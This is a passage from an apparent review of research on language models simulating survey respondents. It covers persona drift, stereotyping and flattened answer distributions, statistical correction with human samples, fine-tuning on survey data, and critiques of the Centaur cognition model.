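Drift means that a model moves away from its assigned persona as a conversation continues. Han and colleagues cite work by Raj and colleagues (2024), which found that persona effects often weaken over long conversations. Much of the other evidence comes from conversations too short to show drift. Reusens and colleagues tested chats with only two replies from the persona. Ji and colleagues tested chats of three to five turns, in which personas made seven of the eight models slightly better at keeping to earlier decisions about the task.

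To measure drift, a researcher can copy a long conversation at several points, ask the same questions in each copy and compare the answers with those from the start. Using copies keeps the questionnaire answers out of the original conversation, where they can influence what the model does next, as Kocielnik and colleagues found. The researcher can also run the same conversation without a persona to see whether the model is returning to its default manner or following the other speaker. People may also change their minds during a long conversation, so a fair test would need human answers collected at the same points.

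## Explanations, and the prompt changes that test them

Researchers have offered four main explanations for these failures. Demographics may predict a person's opinions poorly, outsiders may have written most of the training text about a group, the readout may collect only a single likely answer, and instruction tuning may narrow what a model will say. Each explanation implies that a particular change to the prompt, the readout or the model should help. Trying that change tests the explanation only loosely, because the change can also help for another reason.

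### Demographics say little about a person's answer

If two 45-year-old Hispanic women disagree about a tax, no model can predict both answers from their age, ethnicity and sex. If this is the main problem, the remedy is to give the model facts about each person that bear on the question.

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) took ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts, for instance for toxicity or politeness. They used a regression to predict each rating from facts about the rater, mostly demographics but also some attitudes and habits. These facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings. Similar facts explained 72% of the variance in how ANES respondents voted for president in 2012.

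Hu and Collier then had models answer 21 ANES questions as 600 respondents, with two sets of facts for each question. The more variance in people's answers a regression could explain from the persona's facts, the more the models explained. One of the best models, Tulu-2-DPO-70B, explained about 81% of the variance that the regression did. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' answers often explained almost none. This fits GPT-3's early success at predicting the votes of strong partisans. It also means researchers can check a persona's facts first by running a regression on existing human data. If the facts predict little there, a simulation probably won't do much better.

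However, some of the gains from personas had little to do with the facts in them. On one toxicity dataset, adding a persona raised the variance explained by the base model Llama-2-70B from 17% to 40%, although the raters' characteristics accounted for only about 3%. The extra text probably helped the model with the rating task itself.

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested which facts to include in a persona prompt. They picked 20 questions from each of four surveys from the United States and Germany, the ten on which respondents agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Almost no Germans would object to unmarried couples as neighbours, for example, while Americans split evenly on whether good manners are an especially important quality for children to learn at home. Six open models answered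 as the survey respondents, with each respondent described by five facts chosen for the question.

With personas, the models came closer to the human distribution on the divisive questions than on the others. Without personas, the pattern reversed. The facts in the personas may have helped the models tell people apart, but any text that made the answers more varied could also have helped on the divisive questions. A model without a persona tends to repeat one answer, which works well when nearly everybody agrees and badly when people are split.

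Comparing ways of choosing the five facts gives better evidence that relevance matters. The best method picked the survey answers that correlated most strongly with the target answer in the human data. Letting the model choose worked less well, and its choices were unstable. Even Llama-3.3-70B, the most consistent model, picked its most common choice in only 58% of repeated runs on average. Fröhling and colleagues did not test randomly chosen facts, so their results can't show how much careful selection improves on random selection. The best method also needs human answers to the target question, or to a similar one from an earlier survey.

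Companies often have other records about people, such as purchases. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* tested whether these help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each person's record, wrote a persona and guessed the person's demographics. For each demographic group, the researchers took 30 personas that seemed to belong to it and averaged their stated distributions. The table shows the total variation distance from the human answers on two of the five surveys.

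| What the model received | General Social Survey | OpinionQA, wave 26 |
|---|---|---|
| No demographic information | 0.169 | 0.189 |
| One fact, such as "You are male" | 0.151 | 0.178 |
| Personas from film reviews | 0.169 | 0.197 |
| Personas from shopping histories | 0.163 | 0.189 |
| Personas from another survey (OpinionQA, wave 29) | 0.184 | 0.195 |
| The same, sorted into groups by true demographics | 0.159 | 0.172 |

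Prompts with a single demographic fact did better on both surveys than personas based on film reviews and shopping. This was partly because the model often guessed demographics wrongly, and might put a persona based on a woman's record in the group of men. Grouping the personas correctly removed much of the error.

Personas built from the same survey as the questions did better. When Claude saw a person's demographics and 80% of their General Social Survey answers, the distance on the remaining questions was 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153 in three random splits, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 with the single fact. As with the interview-based twins, extra detail helped when it covered the same topics as the questions.

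The fact that demographics predict people's answers poorly can't explain why models exaggerate group differences. In the General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but Chen and colleagues found that political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. A model that accurately reflected the weak link in the survey would have produced much more similar answers for conservative and liberal personas.

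### Training text describes groups from outside

Most text on the internet doesn't state its author's race, age or disability. When a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the writer may well not be blind. A model trained on such text may therefore answer the way outsiders imagine members of a group would. If so, a prompt should work better when it resembles text written by members of the group.

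Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions with the identity in the prompt. Wang and colleagues used six similarity measures to see which set of human answers the models' replies resembled more.

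When the question was what it is like to belong to the group in America, four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, this was also true in about half or more of the comparisons for people with impaired vision, non-binary people, women and Generation Z, but in fewer than a third for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared in rating tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

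Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their race in writing, so the label appears mostly in text by others. The experiment can't confirm that training text is the cause, because imitation may itself lead anyone to exaggerate an identity. The outsiders and the models were both imitating someone, while the group members answered as themselves.

A prompt can avoid the label by using a name instead. For Black men and women, a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' replies closer to those of group members than the explicit label did. Names helped less for White people. In the study by Lutz and colleagues, surnames likewise reduced stereotyped wording in free text, but they hardly improved survey answers. Names can't help with two of the groups that the models portrayed worst, since no name indicates that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision.

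A life story gives the model much more first-person text. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had base models write about 10,000 of them (this team is not the one that ran the noodle study). Their method, Anthology, has four steps:

1. A base model answers an open request, "Tell me about yourself", and the reply becomes a backstory.
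2. The model reads each backstory and answers demographic questions several times, which gives a probability for each trait.
3. The researchers match each human respondent with a suitable backstory. If a story has an 80% chance of belonging to a woman, 50% to someone over 65 and 90% to a Midwesterner, its score for an older Midwestern woman is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The highest score wins.
4. They add the respondent's demographics to the story and ask the survey questions.

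The table compares these personas with plain biographies that list the same demographics, using average Wasserstein distances from the human answers on three Pew surveys. For backstories written to order, the model received the demographics before it wrote the story.

| Persona | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
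| Llama-3-70B, matched backstory | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Llama-3-70B, backstory written to order | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, matched backstory | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, backstory written to order | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

In Moon and colleagues' table, matched backstories beat biographies on all three surveys with Llama but lost on two of the three with Mixtral. These results are more mixed than the paper's description of Anthology as consistently better than the alternatives. Every method's answers were also much further from the human answers than the two halves of the human sample were from each other.

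On the food and medicine survey, the distance for Llama's personas rose from 0.227 with matched backstories to 0.270 with randomly chosen ones, which is worse than with the biography. A backstory that doesn't fit the persona's demographics seems to do more harm than good.

Even where backstories helped, the reason is unclear. They add a first-person voice, but also length and many details about the person's life. A fair test would present the same details once in the first person and once as an outsider's description. Because a model wrote the stories, they may also contain the stereotypes they are supposed to avoid.

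### The readout asks for one likely answer

A model that always gives a persona's most likely answer makes groups look more unanimous than they are. The model may still have learned the right distribution of answers, in which case asking for that distribution should recover it.

Chen and colleagues gave four models the same General Social Survey profiles and questions, and asked both for a single answer and for a stated distribution of answers. The table shows the results in that order. The last column is the median amount by which demographic groups explained more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's.

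| Model | Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution | Individual answers predicted | Excess variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 → 0.011 | 58.7% → 58.3% | 4.8 → 5.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 → 0.017 | 56.3% → 58.9% | 8.1 → 10.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.056 → 0.023 | 49.6% → 50.9% | 2.6 → 2.6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.072 → 0.016 | 56.9% → 58.2% | 5.1 → 3.1 points |

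Stated distributions were far closer to the human ones in every model. On World Values Survey questions, the divergence fell from 0.27–0.38 to 0.04–0.05 in three models. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, gave unusable replies 85% of the time.

The other two columns hardly improved. Chen and colleagues' demographic lookup table predicted 58.9% of individual General Social Survey answers, and a logistic regression predicted 62.2%, so no model beat either. On the World Values Survey, the best model predicted 27.7% with a stated distribution, compared with 38.8% for the lookup table. Chen and colleagues also gave credit for near misses and for the probability placed on the right answer, and the models still did no better than the lookup table. The new readout repaired the overall spread of answers, but it didn't help the models tell people apart, and it didn't reliably reduce stereotyping. (The medians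 in the last column cover somewhat different questions for the two readouts, so small changes there mean little.)

Meister and colleagues compared models' stated distributions with the guesses of crowd workers, who estimated how groups such as Democrats or women had answered questions about politics and books. The workers' average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.250, and GPT-4 came closer, at 0.204. This is a modest achievement, because people are known to be poor at guessing what members of the other party think. Meister and colleagues also point out that nobody would accept a survey in which the participants guessed other people's opinions.

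Adding real data to the prompt helped more. When Meister and colleagues included the group's actual answers to the five most similar questions, four of the five models did better than with the persona alone. The added answers also considerably reduced a stereotype about reading. With the persona alone, models playing Democrats gave an average 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a given book, while 12% of real Democrats gave that answer.

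Another approach is to let the model reply in its own words and convert the reply into a rating. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The authors work for PyMC Labs and for Colgate-Palmolive, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

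A model playing a customer is shown a product and writes a sentence or two about whether it would buy the product. A second model turns the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with five reference statements, one for each rating from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The closer the reply is to a statement, the higher the probability of that statement's rating. For example, similarities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 would give the five ratings probabilities of 7%, 13%, 20%, 33% and 27%.

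When Maier and colleagues asked directly for a number, the models mostly answered 3, while people mostly answered 4 or 5. Similarity was measured as 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of model and human answers, so 1 is a perfect match. It rose from 0.26 with direct ratings to 0.88 with text answers converted to ratings for GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.80 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

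Some of that spread comes from the conversion rather than from differences between simulated customers. In the example, the conversion spreads a single sentence from one customer across all five ratings. The method can therefore produce a realistic distribution even if every customer says nearly the same thing.

The ranking of the products is more informative, and the figure of 90% of human test-retest reliability comes from it. Maier and colleagues estimated that reliability without questioning anybody twice, by repeatedly splitting each survey's respondents into two random halves and correlating the products' average ratings between the halves. GPT-4o's correlation with the human averages was about 90% of the correlation between halves with converted text and 80% with direct ratings. So the new readout improved the ranking much less than it improved the distribution.

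Removing the demographics from Gemini's prompt raised the similarity of the distributions to 0.91 but cut the ranking score from 92% to 50%. People rated nearly all the products about equally well, with averages close to 4, so a model that rated everything mildly positively could match the distributions without distinguishing good products from bad. Here the persona helped with ranking, which is what a company choosing between products would care about. The method worked similarly well on a question about the product's relevance, but all the evidence comes from two older models and one type of product.

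### Instruction tuning narrows the answers

A base model is trained to predict text by many different writers. Instruction tuning then trains it to produce the replies that developers and raters prefer, which favours one helpful, even-tempered voice. If instruction tuning causes the narrow range of answers, base models should be better than tuned models at simulating a varied population.

Moon and colleagues used base models for this reason. In their experience, instruction-tuned models wrote short, evasive life stories and then made only positive, helpful choices. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), which extends the backstory method, describes chat models' usual voice as liberal, professional and cautious. But the table of backstory results above covers only base models, so it can't show how much the choice of model mattered.

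*SimBench* provides more direct evidence. As Fröhling and colleagues summarise it, instruction-tuned models did best on questions where people largely agree, and base models did best where answers are spread out. That fits the explanation well, since tuning concentrates probability on the most popular answer.

Base models also have weaknesses. In Hu and Collier's test on ANES questions, the base version of Llama-2-70B made less use of the persona than the tuned models of the same size. A wide spread of answers may also be noise, as it was in the census test by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, where base models split their answers almost evenly whatever the question. Zhou and colleagues found that base models got the direction of group differences right about as often as tuned ones, so tuning is unlikely to be the main reason for errors in direction.

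Wang and colleagues tested a narrower version of the explanation. One of their models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained to follow instructions on data that contained no moralising replies. Its answers still varied less than people's, as did those of the other three models. Safety training therefore can't be the only cause, although other parts of instruction tuning might be. The two GPT models gave especially uniform answers. When the researchers sorted 100 of a GPT model's replies for one identity into five categories, the replies typically fell into only three.

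Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to write gibberish. By then its replies contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's did, but they still varied less in meaning. Bang and colleagues had found that a higher temperature also made each persona's survey answers less consistent.

A base model is therefore worth testing when a researcher wants varied free text on a divisive subject, though many commercial services offer only tuned models. For multiple-choice questions, prompting a tuned model for the distribution of answers may recover much of the lost spread.

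### Correcting the result with a small human sample

None of these changes reliably removes the errors, so a researcher may prefer to measure them and correct for them. Weighting the personas to match official statistics is not enough. Song and Hong checked a public set of a million Korean personas and found that the share of each group defined by sex, age and province was within 1.81 percentage points of its share in the April 2026 population register. Weighting can reduce such gaps further, but it doesn't correct the model's answers if they are wrong for a group such as older women in Seoul.

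Correcting the answers themselves requires some people who have answered the same question and whose personas have answered it too. The estimate is then

average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer),

where the first average covers all the personas and the second covers only the people with both answers.

Suppose 70% of 5,000 personas support a policy. The researcher also surveys 200 people from the same population, and 50% of them support the policy, compared with 68% of their personas. The personas overstate support by 18 points on average, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 18 = 52%. This correction removes the model's average error, however large, if the 200 people are a random sample and the researcher has not used their answers to choose the prompt.

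It does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. With N personas and n people, the standard error, or typical size of the random error, is approximately

√(variance of simulated answers / N + variance of (human − simulated) / n).

The 200 human answers alone have a standard error of 3.5 points. If people's answers correlate at 0.6 with those of their personas, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, a small improvement. If they correlate at 0.2, which is about what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins in new studies, the standard error rises to 4.4 points, and the researcher would do better to ignore the simulation and report the 50%.

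Giving the simulated answers less weight avoids this loss, but it can't add information that the simulation lacks. With the best possible weight and a very large number of personas, n people are as informative as n / (1 − r²) people would be without the simulation, where r is the correlation. The 200 people are equivalent to about 312 at a correlation of 0.6, but only about 208 at 0.2, where thousands of simulated respondents add about as much information as eight more interviews.

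The correction for the whole population also doesn't work for groups within it. If the simulation overstates support by 30 points among Democrats and by 6 among Republicans, subtracting 18 from both leaves each group off by 12. A separate correction for each group can use only that group's respondents. A group that makes up a tenth of a sample of 200 has 20 people, and their answers alone have a standard error of about 11 points.

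## Fine-tuning on human answers

A small human sample can correct a simulation's average error, but only on the question those people answered. Survey archives hold people's answers to thousands of other questions. Fine-tuning trains the model on those answers, in the hope that it will do better on questions nobody has asked yet.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights rather than just its input, so the same description of a group leads to different answer probabilities than it did before training. Most of the studies below still name the group or person in the prompt, but they also train the model on what such people said.

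### How the training works

In the simplest version, each training example consists of a group, a survey item and the share of the group that gave each answer. The model assigns a probability to each option, and a formula called the loss measures how far these probabilities are from the human shares. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one group and one item it is

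Σ p(human) × ln [p(human) / p(model)],

where the sum runs over the answer options. The total loss adds up this figure over all groups and items, and training adjusts the weights to make it smaller.

In the crime example, people's answers split 50/30/20 and the model's split 80/15/5. The three terms are 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.235, 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.15) = 0.208 and 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277, so the loss is 0.25 nats. A training step changes each option's score in proportion to the gap between the two distributions. The gap is 0.30 for "very worried", whose score goes down, and 0.15 for each of the other two options, whose scores go up.

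This loss penalizes overconfidence heavily. If the model gave "not at all worried" a probability of 0.1% instead of 5%, that term alone would rise from 0.28 to 1.06. When Suh and colleagues trained a small model on the full distribution of answers to each item, its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.106. Training on only the most common answer gave a distance of 0.163, hardly better than the 0.178 for an even spread over the options.

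Most of these studies freeze the original weights and train low-rank adapters, which add the product of two much thinner matrices to some of the weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter like those of Suh and colleagues trains only 65,536 numbers.

### New questions and groups

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,229 items from Pew's American Trends Panel with answers from 22 groups, such as Southerners, Democrats and people with incomes under $30,000. They fine-tuned four base models on it and tested them on OpinionQA and on 133 items from the General Social Survey, which is run by a different organisation. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the human answers before and after training, using the same prompt format both times.

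| Model | OpinionQA, before → after | General Social Survey, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 → 0.106 | 0.206 → 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 → 0.102 | 0.196 → 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 → 0.096 | 0.187 → 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 → 0.094 | 0.160 → 0.096 |
| Even spread over the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Human answers, resampled | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training reduced the distance by 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and by 39% to 42% on the General Social Survey. The paper's summary gives a reduction of up to 46%, which is more than these averages show. None of the prompt changes reviewed earlier produced gains this consistent. Before training, the smallest model did little better than an even spread, so naming the group had barely helped. After training, the best model was still about three times as far from the human answers as a resample of the same people was.

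Fine-tuning helped groups missing from the training data nearly as much as the groups in it. For each group, Suh and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and the human resample was closed by fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B, the average was 46.7% for the 22 training groups and 43.1% for the others, which included every age group. The figure was lower for some small or mixed groups, such as Orthodox Christians (30%) and people in the "other" racial category (28%).

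A fine-tuned model could improve for every group merely by learning how Americans in general answer polls. To check for this, Suh and colleagues asked their model to answer as one group and compared its answers with another group's. Among real people, answers differ more between groups whose education levels are further apart. The model showed this pattern only after fine-tuning, even though its training data included just two of the six education levels. The fine-tuned model failed on the "other" racial category, perhaps because the people in it have little in common.

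Fine-tuning on human answers also reversed much of the harm that instruction tuning does to option probabilities. On OpinionQA, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 before training, far worse than giving every option equal probability, and 0.109 after, about the same as the base version. On the General Social Survey, it still did worse than the base version, at 0.148 compared with 0.121.

More data would help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave three of the models 72% to 78% of the improvement they got from the full dataset. The researchers extrapolate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data as SubPOP contains to reach a distance of 0.07.

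### New countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of loss to train seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. They then tested the models on new questions, on 8 African countries and on 11 countries with medium-sized economies. As checks, they replaced the country in the test prompt with a randomly chosen one and, separately, shuffled the answer options.

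The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model with the largest gain. The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Test | Untrained | Trained | Trained, wrong country | Trained, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 | 0.753 |
| Training questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 | 0.820 |
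| Training questions, medium-sized economies | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| New questions, medium-sized economies | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 | 0.761 |

Fine-tuned models had less difficulty with new countries than with new questions, so they are more likely to help a researcher extend an existing survey to another country than ask something new.

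Most of the improvement had little to do with the country. On average over the five tests, this model's score rose by 0.210 with the right country and by 0.173 with a wrong one. The other six models kept between about half and nine-tenths of their gain when given the wrong country. This is partly because a randomly chosen country may resemble the right one. But the models also seem to have learned how people everywhere tend to spread their answers over a scale, which is a real improvement but doesn't show that they can tell countries apart.

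Cao and colleagues infer that training made the models more sensitive to the country, because naming the wrong country hurt the trained models more than the untrained ones. However, the simulated countries remained more alike than the real ones, and in the instruction-tuned Llama, training reduced the differences between countries.

### Whether training cures the sensitivity to wording

The last column of the table above is less reassuring than Cao and colleagues suggest, because in four of the five tests, shuffling the options lowered the score more than naming the wrong country did. They call the effect of shuffling small, and it is small compared with the effect of training. But a user of this model would have to worry about the order of the options at least as much as about the country in the prompt.

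SubPOP doesn't show whether training makes a model robust to a reworded persona, because Suh and colleagues trained and tested it in one format, in which the model reads a question about the person and the answer to it. Before training, Llama-3-70B's distance from the human answers on OpinionQA was 0.138 in that format, 0.143 with a first-person biography and 0.209 with an instruction to answer as a member of the group. Switching from the first format to the last therefore increased the distance by 0.071, while training reduced it by only 0.044. A fair test would be to train on one format and score the model on all three, and then do the same with paraphrased questions.

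SubPOP's personas are also short, each naming a single attribute, whereas most silicon samples combine several. Suh and colleagues list combinations of identities among the open questions. Zhou and colleagues found experimentally that a trait lost most of its effect when it was part of a full profile, so success with one-line descriptions may not carry over to long ones.

Results on new topics were uneven. Llama-2-7B's distance fell by two-thirds on a survey about trust in science, from 0.159 to 0.053, but only by a quarter on one about guns, which were not the main topic of any training survey. None of the tests used surveys from after the training period. Pew numbers its surveys in order, and all the OpinionQA surveys came before the last of the training surveys, which run into 2023. The General Social Survey items are from 2022. The results show that a model can answer new questions about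 a period covered by its training data, which is easier than predicting how opinion will change.

### Links between answers

The KL loss treats every item separately, so it doesn't measure whether a model gets the links between opinions right. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support each of two policies, and the parties are the same size. A model that learns these shares perfectly has a loss of zero. If it draws each simulated person's two answers independently from their party's shares, the answers will correlate at 0.36, entirely because of party.

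The real correlation could be anything from 0.20 to 1.00 with the same shares. It would be 0.20 if Democrats who oppose one policy always support the other and Republicans who support one always oppose the other, and 1.00 if everyone gives the same answer on both policies. The model can't learn the real correlation from the training data, because group totals don't record which pair of answers each person gave.

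*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared fine-tuning with persona prompts on the World Values Survey. The fine-tuned model came closer to the human distributions on single items, but neither method fully reproduced the human correlations between items. A researcher studying how opinions correlate would need to train on each person's whole questionnaire and test the correlations directly.

### New experiments

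Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on individual people's answers. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers by 400,491 people in 210 American experiments. Each training example gives a participant's demographics, the treatment they saw, and only one question with their answer. They call the resulting models Socrates.

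Training on single answers can still teach a model the whole distribution. The loss for one person is −ln of the probability the model gave to that person's answer. In the crime example, the average loss is 1.28 nats. Of this, 1.03 nats reflect disagreement among the people and would remain even if the model matched the distribution of answers exactly. The other 0.25 is the same KL divergence as before.

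Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. They also tried preference training, which shows the model a person's real answer next to a different answer from someone with another profile and teaches it to favour the first. Accuracy in the table is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale.

| Model | Accuracy for individuals | Wasserstein distance from the human distribution |
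|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 73.2% | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, preference training | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Even spread | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Human answers, resampled | | 0.125 |

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model was no closer to the human distributions than an even spread of answers. Fine-tuning on human answers cut its distance by 26%. The fine-tuned model was 13% better than plain GPT-4o, the comparison Kolluri and colleagues emphasise, but only 6% better than GPT-4o with five real answers to a similar question in its prompt. Much better models than GPT-4o are also now available.

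Accuracy for individuals fell at the same time, from 72.9% to 69.5%. Some fall is expected when a model stops giving everyone a safe middle answer, because varied guesses miss individuals more often. It also means that the better distribution did not come from better knowledge of who gives which answer. Ahn and colleagues found the same problem in digital twins, where fine-tuning on human answers widened the spread but recovered individual differences less well. Preference training raised accuracy slightly but moved the distribution only about half as far, so researchers have to choose the training that suits their purpose.

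The gains were much larger when the model had seen part of the experiment. In studies with at least four treatments, Kolluri and colleagues held back a quarter of the treatments and trained Llama-3-8B on the rest. When the training data also included written explanations of people's answers, the model's distance from the human answers on the new treatments fell from 0.219 to 0.063, which is less than the distance between the human answers and a resample of them. For new questions in the same studies, it fell from 0.224 to 0.114. Data from about a tenth of a study's participants gave nearly all the benefit for the rest. This method suits a team that has tested ten messages and wants a first look at an eleventh.

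The main scores are calculated separately for each treatment's distribution of answers, but experimenters want to know the difference between treatments. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompted models overstated treatment effects two- to tenfold and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10% to 32% of the time. A model could reduce its average distance from the human distributions by learning how people use a seven-point scale and still predict that a harmful message will help.

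Training also improved the match for nearly every demographic group, by 28.5% on average, but narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups by only 10.6%.

### Centaur

The most prominent fine-tuned model of human behaviour is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *Centaur* (2024) as a foundation model of human cognition. They trained adapters for Llama-3.1-70B on Psych-101, a collection of psychological experiments written out as text. Psych-101 covers more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper. Unlike the models above, Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a record of what that person has done so far.

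Centaur made better predictions than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a commentary that is otherwise critical of it. Binz and colleagues also tested it on participants whose data they had left out of the training, and on tasks it had not been trained on.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether the model needs to understand the task to do this. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and changed the text in three ways:

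- They removed the instructions and kept the record of what happened.
- They removed everything except the choices, leaving only a string of letters.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J.

Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks in the first and third conditions, and on two of them when given only the letters. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices, rather than on the instructions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar suspicion.

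This is good evidence that a high score doesn't require understanding, but not that Centaur ignores the task, since it predicted best with the original text in every comparison. The order to choose J is also an awkward test, because the record that follows shows a participant who plainly isn't obeying it, so a sensible predictor would disregard it too. For *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked Centaur's developers about these findings but had received no reply by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the outlet that the result shifts the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme.

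*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious objection for anyone who wants simulated participants. It distinguishes predicting a real person's next choice from producing a whole series of choices alone. If someone chooses the left option 55 times and then the right option 45 times, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But when the rule has to produce the series itself, it never switches.

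Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play three tasks by itself, reading its own earlier choices instead of a person's:

- **Reversal.** One of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds they swap. In some runs Centaur never adapted. The untrained Llama model predicted choices less well but switched more convincingly. (The comparison data came from a standard learning model, not from people.)
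- **Horizon.** People explore an uncertain option more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its own play did not show the effect.
- **Card sorting.** Players must discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had not trained on this task, and it made many more errors than people do.

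The same gap can appear in a survey. A model that has read 40 of a person's real answers may predict the 41st well but still produce an unrealistic set of answers when it has to write all 41, and only the second task resembles generating a silicon sample.

Other critics object to Centaur as a theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar behaviour implies similar cognition. These objections matter less here because a model can simulate participants without explaining how they think. However, a simulated participant must share people's limits, and critics in a news story by O'Grady (2025) point out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times.

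Centaur may still be useful for generating ideas that researchers then check on people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from fifty experiments in which Centaur simulated the participants, 25 at a time. The researchers then tested these theories in ten experiments with real people, and report that such theories can carry over to humans. Because the theories are tested on people, a flaw in the simulation wastes time rather than producing a false finding.

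### Training on something other than human answers

Fine-tuning helps a simulation match people only if the answers it is trained on come from people. In *Polypersona*, Dash, Karri and colleagues (2025) trained small chat models on 3,568 simulated survey responses from 433 personas, on subjects including health care, finance and education. The main scores, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, measure how closely a text resembles a reference text in wording or meaning. The best ROUGE-1 score was 0.429. Dash and colleagues conclude that their small models are reliable for generating synthetic survey data.

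ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share. "I am very satisfied with my doctor" and "I am not satisfied with my doctor" are opposite answers, but they share six of their seven words and score 0.86, twice the best result in the study. A model can also score well by copying the style of the simulated responses, including any stereotypes in them. These scores don't show what share of real patients are satisfied, or which ones.

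Another approach is to train models for consistency with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model writes and training makes high-scoring output more likely. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai et al., 2025) applied this to conversations in which a model plays a patient, a student or a chat partner. The scores measured whether each line fitted the persona and the earlier lines, and whether the persona kept giving the same answers to questions about itself. Training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

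Rewarding consistency is a direct remedy for drift, which matters because a simulated patient who forgets the diagnosis halfway through is no use for training therapists. But a consistency score is computed without human answers, so it doesn't distinguish a realistic patient from an unrealistic one who never wavers. A persona that repeats a stereotype in every line would score well. Real people contradict themselves, play down symptoms and change their minds. A reward based on human conversations would give the highest score to a persona that contradicts itself about as often as people do, and on the same kinds of subject.

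## Learned control signals inside the model

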